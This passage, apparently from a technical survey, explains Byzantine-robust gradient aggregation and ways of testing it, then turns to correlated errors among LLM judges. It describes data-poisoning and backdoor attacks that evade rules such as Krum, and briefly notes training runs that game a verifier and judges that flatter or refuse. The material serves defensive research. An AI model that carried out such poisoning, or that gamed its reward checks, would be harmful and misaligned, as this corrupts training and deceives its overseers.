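The tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, used 51 workers. Without attackers, the model's best accuracy was 59.6%. In the shift attack, about 20% of the workers moved every entry by one standard deviation. In a separate backdoor attack, 12 workers made smaller changes so that the model would assign any image with a bright square in one corner to a class the attacker chose. The trimmed mean in these tests averages the values nearest the median.

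| Rule | Accuracy under the shift attack (%) | Ordinary accuracy with the backdoor (%) | Marked images sent to the chosen class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | about 43 | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | about 33 | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Bulyan | about 29 | 51.9 | 84.3 |
| Krum | about 20 | 52.5 | 95.1 |

The first column converts the reported drops of 28%, 45%, 52% and 66% into accuracies. These drops must be relative, since a model at 59.6% accuracy can't lose 66 percentage points.

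Accuracy under Krum was about as low as the 20.9% reached when every worker shifted its report by one standard deviation (z = 1) and the server averaged the reports. At z = 1, a hostile vector is about as far from the honest vectors as they are from one another, but it also has identical copies at distance zero, so Krum selects it and applies the full shift. Averaging dilutes the shift to a fifth. Even with 5% of workers hostile, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

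Averaging is still unsafe despite these results, because one more attacker sending a huge vector would ruin the average. Baruch and colleagues suggest combining the two attacks when the attackers don't know which rule the server uses.

The backdoor would be hard to notice from accuracy alone. On handwritten digits, it worked on at least 99.9% of marked images under all three robust rules, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

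The published version of *A Little Is Enough* states that the attack depends on the workers' gradients varying enough to hide the shift. Reducing the noise in honest workers' gradients, for example by using larger batches, therefore reduces the shift an attacker can hide.

### Small steps backward

An attacker who knows the honest gradients can also choose the direction of the error. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) had every attacker send −ε times the average honest gradient, where ε is a positive number. If the server uses that vector, the model moves in a direction that increases the loss.

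One of their examples has six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with an average of about 0.22. Three attackers send −0.1. Krum selects the value with the lowest score. With four neighbors, −0.1 scores 0.0244 and the best honest value, 0, scores 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1. The version that counts one more neighbor would return 0, which at least does no harm.

In high dimensions, this attack is similar to submitting the vector of zeros, which can win when noise is large. If g is the true gradient, the squared distance from −εg to an honest gradient is about (1 + ε)²‖g‖² + ds². Even a single attacker wins when (1 + ε)‖g‖ is less than s√d. With 11 identical attackers among 25 workers, the limit rises to about 3.3s√d. A small ε therefore works better against Krum than a large one, and the attack gets easier as g shrinks during training.

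In tests on CIFAR-10 with 11 attackers among 25 workers, Krum failed when ε was 1 or less but withstood ε = 10. The coordinate-wise median, tested with 12 attackers, failed for positive values of ε and stopped making progress at ε = 0. Both tests used nearly the largest number of attackers that each rule is supposed to tolerate.

Xie and colleagues don't dispute the earlier theorems. Krum's directional guarantee requires the true gradient to be large compared with the noise, and their attack works where that condition fails. They propose adding a requirement to the definition of robustness that the expected output never point against the true gradient. A defense still has to reduce the noise to meet that requirement.

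### Copying an honest worker

When workers hold different data, attackers can do damage without sending any false vector. Karimireddy and colleagues' 2020 paper on bucketing describes the mimic attack, in which all the attackers choose one honest worker and copy its report in every round.

If five attackers among 25 workers all copy one honest worker's gradient, that gradient appears six times. Krum scores it on its 18 nearest neighbors, five of which are at distance zero. Other honest gradients usually have no neighbors at distance zero, so Krum tends to select the copied one. The model then learns mainly from one worker's data. Averaging is much less affected, because the copied gradient gets 24% of the weight and each of the other 19 honest workers' gradients still gets 4%.

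The table gives test accuracy in percent under this attack.

| Rule | Workers draw from the same data | Workers hold different data |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 | 78.93 |
| Centered clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 |

The results for Krum and the two medians varied considerably between runs when workers held different data, but even the geometric median performed much worse than averaging.

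Copying one honest worker's gradient does harm by making Krum return that worker's gradient too often. Honest-input validity doesn't prevent this, because whenever Krum returns the copied gradient, its output is exactly what an honest worker reported.

No filter can reliably flag the copies. A test that rejects a copied vector for its length, direction or distance from the others must also reject the honest original, because the two are identical. A server could instead keep only one of each set of duplicates, but attackers can get around this by adding as much random noise as a fresh batch of examples would produce. Their reports then look like those of five more honest workers with similar data. If the server discards such reports, it will also discard those of five workers who really are honest, and the model will learn too little from a common kind of data.

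The defences limit how much any group of workers can dominate, without trying to identify its members. Bucketing does this by mixing workers' reports before selection, and centered clipping by letting every worker contribute to the output.

### Why it matters who sent what

Krum, the medoid, the medians and Bulyan judge each round separately. In their 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that such rules can leave a permanent error, even when all honest workers draw from the same data. Their theorem covers every training method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the workers' reports within each round. For any such method, there is a problem on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

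δσ²/μ.

Here δ is the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. The variance σ² is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the true gradient. The curvature μ measures how steeply the loss rises. At a distance r from the minimum, the loss is at least μr²/2 above its lowest value. Running more rounds doesn't reduce this error, and neither does adding workers if δ stays the same. The error can be larger when the loss is flatter.

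The proof constructs two situations that produce the same reports. In one example, there are 1,000 workers, the model has one parameter x, δ = 0.12, and σ = μ = 1. In the first situation, all the workers are honest. Each usually reports the gradient x, but reports x − 7.07 with probability 0.02. The average gradient is x − 0.14, so the best value of x is 0.14.

In the other situation, the true gradient is x, the best value of x is 0, and honest workers always report x, but 120 workers are attackers. In each round, about 20 of them report x − 7.07, with the exact number varying as it would by chance in the all-honest case. The server receives the same mixture of values in both situations, so a method that ignores who sent them must give the same answer. That answer misses the best value by at least 0.07 in one of the two situations. The excess loss is then at least 0.07²/2, or about 0.0025,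 which equals δσ²/(48μ).

A server that kept records could tell the two situations apart. When everyone is honest, each of the 1,000 workers reports the unusual value about once in 50 rounds. In the other, the same 120 workers report it about once in six rounds on average, and the other workers never do.

The theorem applies only if there are enough workers for the attackers to imitate random variation in every round. The condition is δn ≥ 4(1 + ln t), so 10,000 rounds require at least 41 attackers. With five attackers, the condition holds for just one round, so the theorem doesn't cover the 25-worker experiments, although they show similar failures.

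The theorem still applies to a method that uses past rounds if the server stores only its own outputs from them. *SpectralKrum*, for example, compares new reports with past aggregates. Shuffling the workers' names would not change those aggregates, so the theorem applies to it.

### Worker momentum

Worker momentum is a simple way to use each worker's history. Instead of its latest gradient gᵢ, worker i sends the running average

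mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ,

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the 19-fold drop in noise variance calculated earlier cuts the standard deviation in each entry from s to about 0.23s. If an attacker adds the same shift every round, averaging over time doesn't reduce it, so a shift of s that used to look normal is now 4.4 standard deviations from the honest mean.

Attackers can shrink the shift to fit the new spread, but then each step does less than a quarter of the damage. With β = 0.99, the allowed shift would be about one fourteenth of the original. A larger β also makes the average slower to follow changes in the true gradient, so the step size has to be smaller.

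Each worker needs its own momentum. If the server instead averages its outputs over time, those outputs already contain any hostile shift, and shuffling the reports would still not change the result.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the average squared gradient over T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to

√((σ²/T)(1/n + δ)).

This goes to zero as training continues, so momentum removes the permanent error. Attackers still slow training. With 25 workers and δ = 0.2, the term 1/n + δ is 0.24, compared with 0.04 when all workers are honest, so reaching the same accuracy would take about six times as many rounds, ignoring constants. Adding more honest-looking workers helps little once δ is much larger than 1/n.

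The proof requires a rule that returns the exact average when there are no attackers, which Krum doesn't do without bucketing. The proof also assumes that workers draw from the same data. Momentum removes random noise, but if one worker has only images of cats and another only images of trucks, their gradients will differ after any amount of averaging, and the mimic attack still works.

Momentum also works only if the set of Byzantine workers stays the same. If it can change each round, the permanent error applies to every method, including momentum. The experiments in *Fall of Empires* allowed such changes by replacing a random subset of gradients in each round. An attacker could also abandon a distrusted account and join under a new name. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants beforehand, which is practical in a data center. This is harder with phones, which may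 each take part only once and would then have no running average to send.

### Centered clipping

Centered clipping, proposed in the same 2021 paper, limits each worker's influence instead of choosing among workers. The server starts from a reference vector v, normally the previous round's output. It measures how far each report is from v, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and adds the average difference to v:

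v ← v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

One worker can move the result by at most τ/n, and f attackers can move it by at most fτ/n. The computation grows in proportion to nd because the server compares each report only with v, not with the other reports.

The earlier example had honest reports of 0.7, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.25, with attackers at −10 and −65. If v is 0.9 and τ is 0.5, all five honest differences from v are small enough to stay unchanged, and they add up to 0.5. Clipping reduces each attacker's contribution to −0.5, so the total is −0.5 and the new value is 0.9 − 0.5/7, or about 0.83. Repeating the step moves it toward 0.8. Krum's answer of 1.1 was closer to the honest average of 1.0, but moving both hostile values anywhere else below v − τ would not change the clipped result.

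Clipping has a clearer advantage against the mimic attack, where every worker's data still influence the model. With a large enough radius and no attackers, clipping returns the plain average.

Its proven guarantee is much weaker than its test results. The proof covers at most 10% attackers and bounds the expected squared error by 4000δρ² plus a term for a poor starting point, where ρ² is again the bound on the expected squared distance between two honest reports. At δ = 0.1, the first term alone is 400ρ², which is far too loose to help choose a rule. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the constants. The radius in the proof also depends on ρ, which the server may not know, but in their tests accuracy changed little for radii between 0.1 and 1,000.

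The theorem on shuffled reports applies to centered clipping without worker momentum, because clipping doesn't track which worker sent each report. Under Baruch and colleagues' attack, clipping without momentum lost substantial accuracy, as did the other robust rules. The main comparison trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 32 images. Five workers were attackers, except in the test of small backward steps, which used 11. Momentum generally improved every rule, and clipping with momentum did best in almost every test. Under the small-shift and backward-step attacks, it was nearly as accurate as averaging without attackers.

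### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Krum still performs poorly in more recent tests when workers hold different data. *SpectralKrum* (2025) compares its own method with eight others on CIFAR-10, over more than 56,000 training rounds. The images are divided so unevenly that a worker may see only some of the ten classes. The seven attacks include reversed gradients, false labels, a backdoor and shifts that stay within the spread of honest updates. Krum's mean accuracy across the attacks was 26–28%, worse than the coordinate-wise median's. Random guessing would give about 10%.

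The new method tries to make honest clients look more alike before selection:

1. Store recent outputs, typically 50, and find the few dozen directions in which they vary most.
2. Describe each new report by its position along those directions, ignoring the rest.
3. Use these shorter descriptions to find the n − f − 2 inputs with the best Krum scores.
4. Discard any selected report with an unusually large component outside the stored directions, then average the remaining full reports.

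This partly addresses the room for error that high dimensions create, since step 4 should detect an error in one unusual direction. The method was competitive against reversed gradients and attacks designed to exploit its stored directions. But it had no consistent advantage over simpler rules when attackers used false labels or kept their shifts within the spread of honest reports. Reports from these attackers vary in the same directions as honest ones, so step 4 cannot detect them. *SpectralKrum* also acknowledges that an attacker who knows the method can imitate both the positions in step 2 and the component tested in step 4.

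The Shakespeare experiment by Bolatov and colleagues offers some evidence from outside image recognition. However, the server mixed the gradients before applying Krum, so the result supports Krum combined with averaging more than selection alone. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, so it could look normal even if attackers had taught the model a particular response to a rare phrase.

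## Testing an aggregation rule before and during training

Published attack tests show how a rule behaved with other people's sources and data. Before relying on a rule, a designer should test it on the sources it will aggregate, starting with the checks that take the least effort. Most of these checks need trusted items, which are examples whose correct labels the designer knows independently of the sources.

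### A run without attackers

The designer trains one model with the chosen rule and another with plain averaging, using only honest sources, then compares their accuracy for each class and each source. Overall accuracy can hide a failure, as it did when models trained on imbalanced digit data learned only the most common digits.

Apparent robustness can be a sign of a problem with the aggregation rule. In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (2021), several organizations trained a shared model while some of the training labels were false. Krum's accuracy stayed at 0.6896 however many labels were false, because Krum chose the same organization's model every time. That organization had clean labels but lacked some of the classes, so the shared model never learned them.

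A single run without attackers is not enough to judge an aggregation rule. *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022) compared rules on brain scans from different medical centers, with no attackers. Krum's best and worst runs differed by 15%, while the other rules all reached 75% accuracy, so a designer who ran Krum only once could have misjudged it.

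### How often each source is selected

Logging the selections would have revealed the device-identification failure within a few rounds. *GPFL* (2024), a paper on choosing clients for each training round, uses two simple records that also work here: the share of clients selected at least once so far, and a histogram of how often each was selected.

If Krum were equally likely to select any of 20 workers, a particular worker would have about a 0.6% chance of going unselected for 100 rounds. After 200 rounds, the chance that any of the 20 remained unselected would be below 0.1%. If Krum has not selected a worker by then, the rule is almost certainly excluding that worker. If it selects one worker in far more than a twentieth of the rounds, attackers may be copying that worker.

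Uneven counts can be harmless. A worker with larger batches sends less noisy gradients, so Krum may select it more often without excluding any kind of data from training. Interpreting the counts therefore also requires the accuracy on each worker's data.

The log should credit every judge who gave the selected score. If three judges all give the median score of 4 and the program credits only the first in its list, the other two will appear to have been ignored.

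### A wrong guess about f

Many rules need a value for f, but the designer rarely knows how many sources are Byzantine. The count also includes sources that are faulty without being deliberate attackers. For example, *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) treats flattery and safety refusals by language-model judges as Byzantine faults.

The test is to plant a known number of attackers and vary f, the assumed number, above and below it. Some rules fail abruptly when f is too low. With 20 values, a trimmed mean set to f = 3 drops the three lowest and three highest and averages the remaining 14. If four attackers each report a million, one of those values stays in the average and raises it by about 71,000.

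Multi-Krum averages n − f inputs, so it can go wrong if f is set too low or too high. With three attackers among 20 workers and f set to 1, it averages 19 inputs, at least two of them from attackers. With f set to 8, it averages 12 inputs and leaves out at least five honest workers, quite possibly those with the rarest data.

Krum has a less obvious failure when f is too high, because it then scores each input on fewer neighbors. With seven workers and f set to 4, it counts only the nearest neighbor, so if two attackers send the same vector, both score zero and Krum selects that vector. This setting violates Krum's requirement that n > 2f + 2, but a program that doesn't check the requirement will run anyway.

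*Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) estimates f instead of fixing it, then averages the n − f updates nearest to the one Krum would select. An estimated f needs the same test, since attackers may be able to influence it.

### Ties, missing reports and scales

Ties are more common in panels with an even number of judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, formed panels from 32 language models and found average tie rates of at most 1.3% with five or seven judges, but 2.1% to 12.3% with four or eight. An odd panel can still tie when there are three or more labels. For example, nine votes can split 4–4–1.

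The treatment of ties can change whether a panel's majority vote appears more accurate than its average judge. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five small models choose the better of two answers under two prompts each, giving ten votes per pair. The votes tied on 13% of pairs. Counting ties as errors gives the majority an accuracy of 60.3%, below the average judge's 63%. Breaking them at random would give about 67%.

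An aggregation rule also needs to specify how to handle missing votes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, keeps invalid answers in the denominator and returns a label only if more than half of all slots contain it. If three of seven judges gave no valid answer and the other four split three to one, this rule would return no decision, whereas counting only the valid votes would give a 75% majority.

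One test for gradient aggregation is to make a worker send NaN ("not a number"), the value that many programs produce after an invalid calculation. If an array contains NaN, NumPy's `argmin` returns its position instead of the smallest number's. A simple implementation of Krum may therefore select the broken worker's gradient, which would ruin every parameter in a single step.

The designer can test how the program handles differences in scale by multiplying one judge's scores by ten. If the program rescales scores properly, the result stays the same. A similar scale error occurs with gradients when a worker sends the sum over its 32 examples instead of the average. Krum will probably never select that worker's gradient, so the model loses the worker's data even though nobody attacked.

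### Effective votes

Every guarantee for these rules depends on the number of corrupted inputs, regardless of the cause. The median of nine scores is robust to four bad ones, but a single misleading phrase might fool five judges at once. The designer therefore has to measure how often the sources of the inputs make the same mistakes.

For each judge, write 1 for every trusted item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right. Let φ be the average correlation between two judges' lists. If each list has variance v, the average of k lists has variance

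(v/k)·(1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average of N independent lists would have variance v/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

N = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

A panel of k judges has k effective votes when φ = 0 and one when φ = 1. As k grows, the number of effective votes N approaches 1/φ, so adding judges with the same correlation soon stops helping.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. Three of the datasets had 100 human labels per item, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. On MNLI and SNLI, the models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On AlphaNLI they chose the more likely of two explanations, and on RewardBench the better of two answers. Each test used 1,000 items.

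| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote (%) | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene (%) | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy (%) | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge (%) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent judges (%) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

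The last row comes from a simulation. Kohli measured how often each judge confused each pair of labels on easy, medium and hard items, then drew the nine votes independently at those rates. Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated result. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

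On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Using judges from different model families did little to reduce the correlation between them. Judges from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than judges from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603, came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate.

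### How far the result goes

Kohli's four tests all involve picking from two or three labels, so the correlation may differ for long written answers or code. Many items are ambiguous, and for those the most common human label is only the most popular opinion. In 28 cases, two labels tied as the most common among the 100 annotators, and the dataset's label depended on the order in which a Python counter stored them. Switching those labels changes the panel's accuracy by up to 0.7 points, which is more than its 0.2-point lead over the best judge on MNLI. Kohli also replaced 28 unreadable votes with pseudo-random labels. These values are made up, but there are too few to matter much.

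The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified that judge using the same answers used to score it. The prediction for independent judges may also be too optimistic, because it uses human disagreement to measure difficulty, and different items may be hard for models.

Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent votes.

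There is more dispute about how to interpret the effective number of votes, which is meaningful only for a stated purpose. Kohli's formula gives the 32 judges that Li and colleagues tested only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. When Li and colleagues calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would match the human distribution as closely as the panel does, they got 2.3 to 3.75. A measure of how varied the judges' errors are gave 4.2 to 6.5.

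The effective number of votes doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote either. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones, the effective number rose to 3.83, but the majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, against 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations with only about 2.6 effective votes still outperformed every member.

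### Rules that model shared errors

Kohli argues that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from about two. This may hold for weighted votes, but other rules can use the pattern of agreement. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves this with an extreme example. The votes scatter when the true label is 0, while most judges agree when it is 1, but the answer they agree on is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each judge alone does no better than chance, so weighting individual votes is useless, but in a large panel the amount of agreement reveals the label almost perfectly.

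The practical method learns how strongly each pair of judges votes together under each true label, without being given those labels. With six judges, it was right on 90% of relevance judgments, compared with 82% for a weighted vote and 80% for a plain majority. On toxicity the figures were 79%, 72% and 69%, and on summaries 68%, 61% and 60%.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead look for hidden factors that sway many judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. One of their two versions was the most accurate method on five of six classification and preference datasets. But the wrong version can be less accurate than a plain majority vote. On one preference dataset, the two versions scored 69.5% and 54.3%, while majority vote scored 62.6%.

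Neither group used Kohli's data, so the disagreement is unresolved. Hossain and colleagues tested two filters for shared errors on eight fact-checking datasets, and neither beat a plain majority vote overall, which is a reason for caution. A designer who has items with trusted labels can compare a model of shared errors with the majority vote, and keep the model only if it does better on labelled items that weren't used to choose it.

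### One party with several accounts

If one party controls several accounts, every input from those accounts counts toward f. Suppose ten annotator accounts choose among four labels and one person runs three of them. Then f is 3, and guaranteeing an honest winner requires more than 12 accounts. A designer who counts the person as one attacker would set f to 1 and wrongly conclude that five accounts are enough.

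If anyone can open any number of accounts, no value of f is safe, because an attacker facing 20 honest workers can open 21 accounts. The designer has to add protection outside the rule, for instance by verifying who is behind each account before training starts. The designer can then combine each party's reports into one before comparing parties, so that f again refers to the number of parties rather than accounts. If the reports are combined with a median or a vote, the output is still an existing report.

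The same applies to judges. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt for a model already in use added little. If four of seven judges use the same model with different prompts, a faulty update to that model affects a majority of the judges. The test is to corrupt all the inputs that share an owner, a model or a provider at the same time, and check whether the result still holds.

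### Repeating the checks

A panel that passes these tests before training may fail later, because the model starts producing different answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. In another study they cover, half of the training runs on one mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into empty answers. This behavior was established within about 170 steps, so a check every 500 steps would have come too late.

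At each check, the designer needs correct verdicts on a fresh sample of the model's current answers. If reward is rising while accuracy on that sample falls, training should stop. A sample of 100 has a standard error of about three percentage points when accuracy is 90%, so it can reveal a collapse but not a slow one-point decline. The designer should log these results together with the selection counts and error correlations.

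### A panel of seven judges

Suppose a designer wants to reward written answers on a scale from 1 to 5, can pay for seven grades per answer and has 300 answers with trusted scores. The seven most accurate judges are probably not the best panel, but they are a natural starting point. For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues always found a better panel by replacing at most two of the most accurate judges with judges who ranked 15th or lower individually. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and their measure of how varied the judges' errors were rose by 25% to 56%.

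With 32 candidates and seven places, that search covers 6,475 panels. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, so luck may explain some of the small gains in accuracy. The designer should choose a panel using 200 of the trusted answers and check it on the other 100. No model should appear more than once in a panel.

With seven judges, the rule can be the median of their rescaled scores, which is the fourth in ranked order and withstands three bad judges. If a judge returns no score, the program takes the lower median of the remaining scores. If there are fewer than five scores, it gives no reward and drops the answer from training.

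Next, the designer submits an empty answer, a single colon and a few stock opening phrases to the judges. If four judges give any of these a passing score, the median will also be a passing score, and the designer will need to remove some of those judges.

The last comparison is between the panel and the best single judge. At Kohli's average correlation, seven judges amount to 2.09 effective votes, so the panel may be no more accurate than that judge. It would then serve to protect against one judge going wrong, and would need seven times as many calls. That protection is probably worth the extra calls when a model will be trained for thousands of steps to raise the reward, but the best judge may be enough for a one-off evaluation.

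### A pool of 20 gradient workers

Suppose 20 machines hold different data and the designer wants protection against any three. The designer first needs to know who runs the machines. If one team administers five, a single stolen password compromises them all, making f equal to 5.

With f = 3, no selection rule can have a robustness coefficient below 20/14, or 1.43, while the lower bound for rules in general is 3/14, or 0.21. There is little reason to use Krum unless somebody must be able to trace each step to one machine. Centered clipping with worker momentum is a better first candidate, although three attackers in 20 is more than its proof covers, so the choice depends on experiments. The geometric median after nearest-neighbor mixing is a sensible alternative to test alongside it.

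Both rules go through the same tests. The designer compares each with averaging in several runs without attackers, then in runs with three and five planted attackers, including some that copy an honest worker. The comparison covers the lowest accuracy on any machine's data as well as the average accuracy. Clipping doesn't select a report, so the log should instead record how often it shortens each worker's report and by how much. If it heavily shortens one honest worker's report in every round, the clipping radius is too small for that worker's data.

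If the designer trusts all 20 machines and is worried only about crashes and overflow, rejecting malformed vectors and averaging the rest is simpler than Krum, and the model learns from all of them. If an auditor requires each step to be traceable to a single machine, Krum with f = 3 will work only with large batches, and its selection log will be the most important record of the run.
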